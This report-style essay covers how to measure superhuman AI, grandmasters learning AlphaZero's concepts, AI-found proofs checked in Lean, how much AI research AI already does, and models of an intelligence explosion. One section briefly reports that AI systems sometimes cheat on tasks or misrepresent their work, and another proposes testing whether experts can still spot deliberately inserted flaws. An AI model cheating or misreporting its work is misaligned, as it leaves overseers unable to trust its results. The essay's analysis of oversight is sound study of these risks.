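If Elo grows forever, so do the odds, and the reverse is also true, so either can be used to judge whether progress has a limit. Accuracy and time between failures can differ even on this, because accuracy can't exceed 100% but time between failures can keep growing. The best measure depends on what someone wants to know. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes an exam mark, but for a hospital it means a tenth as many mistakes.

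### When the exam questions run out

Ordinary tests have a maximum score, and systems that reach it are tied even if one is much better than another. Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest meaningful score. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and a system can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

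A harder exam postpones the problem without solving it, because the people who write the exam usually need to know the answers to mark it. It can show that an AI has caught up with them, but not how far it has surpassed them. Pachocki describes a similar difficulty at OpenAI, where the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

Genewein and colleagues favour benchmark stitching, which joins several tests into one longer scale. If one model takes an easy test, another takes a hard test and a third takes both, the third model's results can be used to compare the other two. Like Elo, the method chains comparisons, so it can show progress across many years and tests. It still can't separate two systems that both get full marks on the hardest test.

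To assess AI that outperforms people, evaluators need tests that don't depend on anyone knowing the answer in advance. Direct contests such as chess matches, hacking competitions and forecasting tournaments meet this condition, and so do problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. An engineer who asks an AI to make a program run twice as fast doesn't need to know how to do it herself, because she can time the result and test whether the program still works.

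The proof checker Lean makes many theorems easy to check in the same sense. A mathematician writes the statement in Lean's formal language, the AI supplies a proof, and the software verifies every step. In the days before Alpöge's announcement, according to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed what checkers should ask about such a proof:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
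- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies the steps?

Only the first question requires someone to understand the mathematics, and they need to understand only the statement, which may be a few lines long, rather than the proof. The last question matters because a bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But he notes that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

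Open research problems are also useful because the AI can't have memorised the solution. They can also show how quickly AI ability is changing. In 2016, the quantum-computing researcher Henry Yuen left open a question about repeated quantum games. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he describes giving it to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. About a month later, he received a write-up of an AI proof.

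An open problem works as a test only once, and nobody knows beforehand how difficult it is. Companies also tend to announce the problems they solved without listing the ones they tried, so readers can't work out the success rate. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, since he assumed the company had attempted it. Precisely stated open problems also leave out much of what researchers do, including deciding which problems are worth stating.

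### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

All of these tests measure how well a machine performs, but they don't show whether people can understand what it has learned. To test this, Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four of the world's best chess players, as described in the published version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

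AlphaZero searches many lines of play before it chooses a move. The researchers compared the activity inside its neural network along the line it selected with activity along worse lines. They treated each pattern that was stronger in the selected line as a possible concept. For example, one pattern might correspond to manoeuvring pieces from one side of the board to the other.

Many of these candidate concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then improved on positions it had not seen, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games,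 leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but without explanations in words or concept labels. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
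|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The preprint names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but doesn't match the names to the scores.

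In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line also put the bishop there, but first moved it two squares further to attack a knight and provoke the opponent into pushing a pawn. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

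The result is encouraging but weak. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other puzzles. Seeing so many strange moves may have prompted the players to look for more of them, whether or not they had learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this strong are less susceptible because they already look for non-obvious ideas. The filtering also selected concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many.

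One idea, giving up material for more space, didn't get across. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in the first round rejected the idea in a new position in the last round. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may just need more examples.

In an earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts inside the network, even though it was trained without any human games. This overlap helps to explain why the teaching worked, because a grandmaster could learn a new concept as a combination of familiar ones. In chess, people and AlphaZero play by the same few rules, so the overlap may be smaller in less constrained fields.

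### Proofs that AI found

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture provides a test of understanding outside games. It concerns whether quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. For any quantum program, the chance that it answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the data, always between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, at least one bit substantially influences the polynomial's value unless the polynomial is nearly constant. If so, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum program by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly mattered. On most random data, it would need more looks than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

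The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) worked on the problem with a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof and that the system later improved the result twice. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the full proof and told PSI that it extended several existing lines of research and brought everything together "in a rather magical way". When Aaronson wrote about the proof, two days after PSI announced it in November, the four had already written a shorter exposition.

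Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because Lean had checked it and people he trusted had understood it. The AI's work therefore still reached everyone else through a chain of people, from the four specialists to Aaronson to the readers of his blog. The specialists could follow an argument they had not managed to find, as also often happens between human mathematicians.

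The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at the other extreme, since people can check it but so far can't follow it. Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean code and no paper. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library confirmed the result the next day, but McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects that it will probably take mathematicians years to extract the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something people can't understand doesn't deserve to be called a proof. This is mainly a dispute about a word, since the code establishes that the hypothesis is true either way.

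The proof's length is a poor guide to its depth. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put a written version at 60,000 pages, after first claiming as a joke that it would exceed 250,000. Alpöge had made no effort to keep it short and thought most of it was probably unnecessary. Zador, who is not a mathematician, adds that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to the way Deep Blue searched through chess moves. If that is right, the proof is hard to understand because it is long, and a shorter version might be clear.

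OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be a better candidate for an idea that is foreign to people. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, called the proof's central construction "alien craziness" in messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*. She also complained that the paper was terribly written, with claims scattered throughout and irrelevant citations. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled an answer from all over the paper, so an AI was already acting as an intermediary between the proof and its human reader. However, Moshkovitz made these comments on the day OpenAI released the proof, which is far too soon to conclude that people can't understand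 it.

### What would show a gap in kind

The evidence from chess and mathematics counts against a gap in kind for now. It bears mostly on two of the five marks of such a gap, that people can't check the machine's answers and can't follow its explanations. Even a long delay before people understood a machine's proof would not be enough to change this conclusion, because some proofs contain no illuminating idea. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through almost two thousand cases. Nobody can hold all those cases in mind, but that doesn't mean the computer understood something people couldn't.

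Stronger evidence would come from an idea that AI systems could learn and people couldn't. Suppose one AI taught an idea to others from a few dozen examples, and they used it to prove new theorems. If the best mathematicians still couldn't use it after years of study, with patient AI tutors and every shortcut anyone could devise, their limitation would be much like the one that keeps chimps from learning algebra. The AlphaZero study has the right design for a small version of this test, since it starts with concepts that another AI can learn and then measures whether people can learn them too. To show convincingly that people can't, a study would need many more concepts, unlimited study time and a comparison group, and people would have to improve no more than they do with ordinary practice. The AlphaZero study's two declines and three unchanged scores, on a handful of puzzles each, are much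 weaker evidence.

People could separately lose the ability to check an AI's work. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but people still have to read the statement being proved and confirm that it means what they intended. No such tool exists for business strategies, military plans or proposed laws. Researchers could test people's judgement in these fields by showing experts pairs of AI-written plans, after another AI has deliberately inserted a serious flaw into one plan in each pair. If experts identified the flawed plan 90% of the time with today's systems but only 50% of the time with later ones, they would be doing no better than guessing with the later systems, and human approval would no longer be a safeguard.

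Some people have stopped checking each mathematical result. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. This is reasonable where the companies have repeatedly backed their claims with Lean certificates, since a false proof would probably be caught. A good record in mathematics is much weaker evidence that an AI's advice on running a country is good, because mistakes there may take decades to show.

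## How much AI research AI systems already do

As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies and run many of the experiments, but people still choose most of the research questions and decide which results to believe. Premise 1, that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, is already partly true. Nearly all the data from inside the companies comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and choose what to publish.

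### Writing code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its working software. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more if it includes scripts and experimental code.

Writing a large share of the code would mean little if engineers then had to rewrite it. Anthropic has another copy of Claude read coding sessions and decide whether the agent clearly succeeded without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure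 debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. Claude may overlook the same kinds of mistakes when judging as it makes when coding, so 76% may be too high, but that bias can hardly explain a 50-point rise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the median was close to zero in February and climbed steeply in late July. He guesses that staff got access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

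Agents in OpenAI's research organisation now run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) called this more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours pursuing a mistake adds a full workday to the total.

### Running experiments

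AI is very good at running experiments when someone has set the goal and the way to score it. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up training code, and a skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result doesn't mean real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison between the two models is more informative because both had the same task.

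A harder test gave agents an open research problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. Researchers then calculate how much of the gap a method closes:

share of gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

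If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that scored 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the real gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97% of it. They ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute.

The agents worked for about 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people put in during a 40-hour week, so they weren't necessarily better per hour. That matters little to a company that can buy another 800 agent-hours whenever it likes. The more serious limitations are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Much of a researcher's skill is guessing which small-scale successes will also work at full scale, and this project did not show that the agents can do that.

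Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute also grew significantly. Agents now do much of the troubleshooting too. Researchers post fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and a team that used to hold office hours for people with broken experiments has stopped.

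### Choosing what to try

Anthropic tested the research taste of Claude models on 129 points in real sessions, from January to March 2026, where one of its researchers had set off on what turned out to be a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

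These numbers don't mean that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately selected cases in which the researcher could have done better. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *s* of a researcher's decisions are of the weak kind. The model then wins about

0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*)

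of all comparisons, which reaches one half when *s* is about 0.68. On this rough estimate, Claude would choose better on average only than a researcher who goes astray more than two-thirds of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is stronger evidence, since the cases stayed the same.

AI systems do worse on other tests of judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

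A likely reason is that developers can't easily train for this kind of judgement, because the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear. AI does better when an experiment gives the answer sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to reject the bad ones.

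Anthropic answers that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. This is a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence for it so far. The next-step test gives it some support, though the poor results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that AI hasn't acquired taste yet.

### Judging results

After an experiment, someone has to work out whether the result is real and, if it is disappointing, why. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. This is a serious fault in a researcher even if it is rare, because if one result in fifty is false and nobody knows which, someone has to check all fifty.

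AI can do some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the reviewer is useful alongside human review. The test doesn't show whether it could replace human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs they had caught.

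### How much AI does without help

These four kinds of work overlap in practice, so it helps to know how much of the total AI can do alone. According to a September 2026 Anthropic report cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Of the figures from inside the companies, this one supports premise 1 most strongly.

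The percentage depends on what counts as high-level supervision. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work to Claude. Many of them must have used a looser standard than the measure that stood at 1% in March 2026. A steep rise within one measure is still meaningful if Anthropic applied it the same way each time.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system seems to need supervision. In OpenAI's own data from the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

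High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This understates its importance, since a decision to abandon a project may fit in one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The division of labour is similar among Claude Code users in general. Anthropic found that they make about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

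### Measuring tasks by human time

METR's time horizon compares tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR hired programmers to do many of the tasks and timed them. For example, people took about eight hours to write new graphics chip code that sped up a program for testing trading strategies, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

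P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

- *t* is the time that the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.
- β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a horizon of eight hours and β equal to 1 succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks, a third of 16-hour tasks and a fifth of 32-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can give it only tasks of up to two hours. The model may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

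| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes |
| Early 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 1.5 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 update | GPT-6 Astra | about one working week |

Anthropic gives the first three figures and reports that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. By spring 2026, METR was running out of long enough tasks and could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. The January version of its test had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

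*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, taking this figure and the one for GPT-6 Astra from The Information. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is less than six doublings away and would arrive in about 20 months if that pace continued.

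The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

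Increasing the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress may have come from crossing the range between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that range can't explain the more recent gains.

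The recent pace of progress does not by itself prove that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a similar acceleration in its own capabilities index to April 2024, when AI wrote very little of the companies' code. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning, and new training methods can speed up progress whether people or AI invent them.

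A week of research also differs from a week-long task with a checkable answer, because it involves many decisions that nobody can grade automatically. The time horizon is good evidence that AI can carry out long tasks, but weaker evidence that it can decide which tasks to do.

### Why more code is not the same as faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

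Some of the extra work is also work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have helped customers, but they did not make the next model arrive four years sooner. In Anthropic's earlier staff survey, tasks that would not otherwise have been done made up 27% of the work employees did with Claude's help.

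Amdahl's law also applies here. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with the rest too, so the actual gain is larger. But OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and experiments still have to wait for compute.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are another uncertain guide. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Yet Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions, from a survey of 16 employees, when it concluded in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6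 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

Even a real fourfold gain in productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that overall progress would double if everyone at a company worked about five times as fast. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contrasts this with a much more cautious estimate from Anthropic, which implies that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about forty times. Nobody has directly measured how productivity gains translate into faster progress, and the two estimates differ about eightfold.

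*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which the update converts to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That is far less than eightfold, but it would still fit about 20 months of progress at the historical rate into a year. Whether the speed-up then leads to further speed-ups depends on the returns to research effort, *r*.

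### When AI might do all of it

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group uses two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, stronger milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

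AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward considerably in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates hardly changed in August. In the 10 November update, every author predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Until then, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and even he had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

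The main reason for the November change was METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. This is better evidence than a count of lines because it concerns the speed of research and comes from outside the company. But it is a single estimate for one company, and the extra speed could be anywhere from 30% to 200%. The update was also written quickly, and it says that it may contain modelling errors but that these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

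Any such forecast has to connect present measurements to a milestone that no AI has reached. The group's earlier method used time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which finite time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. This avoids having to choose a time horizon, but faster coding doesn't guarantee better research taste, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would need. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks are a reason to forecast a later date than a projection from coding alone would give.

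In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He meant that someone would tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so "completely autonomously". He based the forecast on a technological trend that he expected to accelerate further. Clark sees data that outsiders don't, but his company also benefits if investors believe him. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

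Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and Pachocki as well as academics, are more tentative. They cite extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously.

Field and colleagues found that AI researchers' opinions depended partly on where they worked. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. People at the companies thought academics hadn't seen how fast things were moving, and more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

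This sample doesn't show how common these views are, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of those who agreed through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence from inside the companies existed. One company researcher suggested that you could put automation "on a calendar" by asking when AI would reach a 40-hour time horizon, perhaps five doublings away. AI reached roughly that horizon about a year later, but companies still needed people to choose the questions.

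## Whether progress can outrun diminishing returns

Premise 2 of the explosion argument is that automated research adds capacity faster than new ideas get harder to find. Several groups have used an equation from economics to estimate whether this is true for AI software. Most of their central estimates favour acceleration, but they are uncertain enough that the opposite could be true.

### The proportionality thesis

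The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this condition the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 such steps, the newest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

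Chalmers also describes how this could fail. A 10% increase in one generation might allow only a 5% increase in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would be only about 21%. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, although he thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people or machines decide not to build the next generation.

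His main reason for expecting proportionate returns is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He argues that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Thorstad also objects that the comparison confuses intelligence with design ability, since Turing may have had many contemporaries who were more intelligent but couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections are sound, and we can't infer what happens after twenty rounds of improvement from one example from the 1930s and 1940s.

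However, Chalmers's argument works with a weaker thesis. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence, and it can be about an ability other than intelligence, as long as having more of that ability makes a system better at creating systems with it. Programming is an obvious candidate.

He also admits that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. Later work mostly avoids this problem by measuring software efficiency instead.

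### The growth equation

Forethought illustrates diminishing returns with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, and so two months, after which the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

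If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish them in six weeks. If the third takes four and a half, four AIs finish those in about five weeks. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In this simple model, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The general version comes from the economics of innovation, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

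dA/dt = k × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

- A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves.
- L is the amount of research labour at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage that the team can add.
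- k is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of improvement:

growth rate of A = k × L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, the amount of labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = k × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

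In a software intelligence explosion, compute (C) is fixed, so only A changes on the right side of the equation. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls. If they are equal, software keeps improving at a steady percentage rate.

The condition is usually written in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress speeds up when r is above 1. When people do the research, L<sup>λ</sup> has to grow exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup> for software to improve at a steady percentage, so each doubling of research effort supports r doublings of efficiency. We can therefore estimate r before AI has taken over the work.

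The letter r can be confusing, because Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt once AI supplies the labour. The ratio λ/β and Ord's exponent both equal 1 when λ = β, but they differ otherwise. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25.

The equation assumes that research labour rises in proportion to efficiency. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, considers a much less favourable rule, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first would then improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent, and progress would be only slightly faster than linear. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity theory, thinks it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those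 in chess.

That rule poorly describes an AI company, which can turn better software into more copies of a model, though it might describe a single machine that keeps getting smarter. Each extra copy may help less than the last, but λ already accounts for that.

### Three possible futures

For example, suppose three cases differ only in β. In each, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months.

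| β | r | Length of each doubling | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 times the last | 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3, 16 | about 25 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | unchanged | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.84 times the last | 4, 3.4, 2.8, 2.4, 2 | about 21 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. In the last case, each doubling of efficiency makes a further improvement of the same percentage 1.19 times as hard. But it also doubles the number of AI researchers, who together work 1.41 times as fast, so progress still accelerates.

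In the last case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

4 + 3.4 + 2.8 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 25 months

This is singular growth, which no real system can achieve. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can run only so fast. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems arrive one at a time. The first ten doublings take 21 of the 25 months, and the infinitely many that remain all fall in the last four. The equation may still be a reasonable guide to the early doublings.

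Whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it speeds up depends on the difference between them. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 14 months. Estimating r is therefore not enough to predict how fast an explosion would be.

Software could still improve a lot if r is below 1. Forethought expects full automation to speed up progress immediately, because millions of AI researchers would start work at once. As a rough guess, software efficiency might double every month or two at first, compared with about every six months when Forethought's report came out in 2025. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow throughout, but software would become about 30 times as efficient in the first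 ten months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown, though both are hard to measure. If software efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r is 1.5.

Forethought collected estimates from several fields. All but the last come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
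|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

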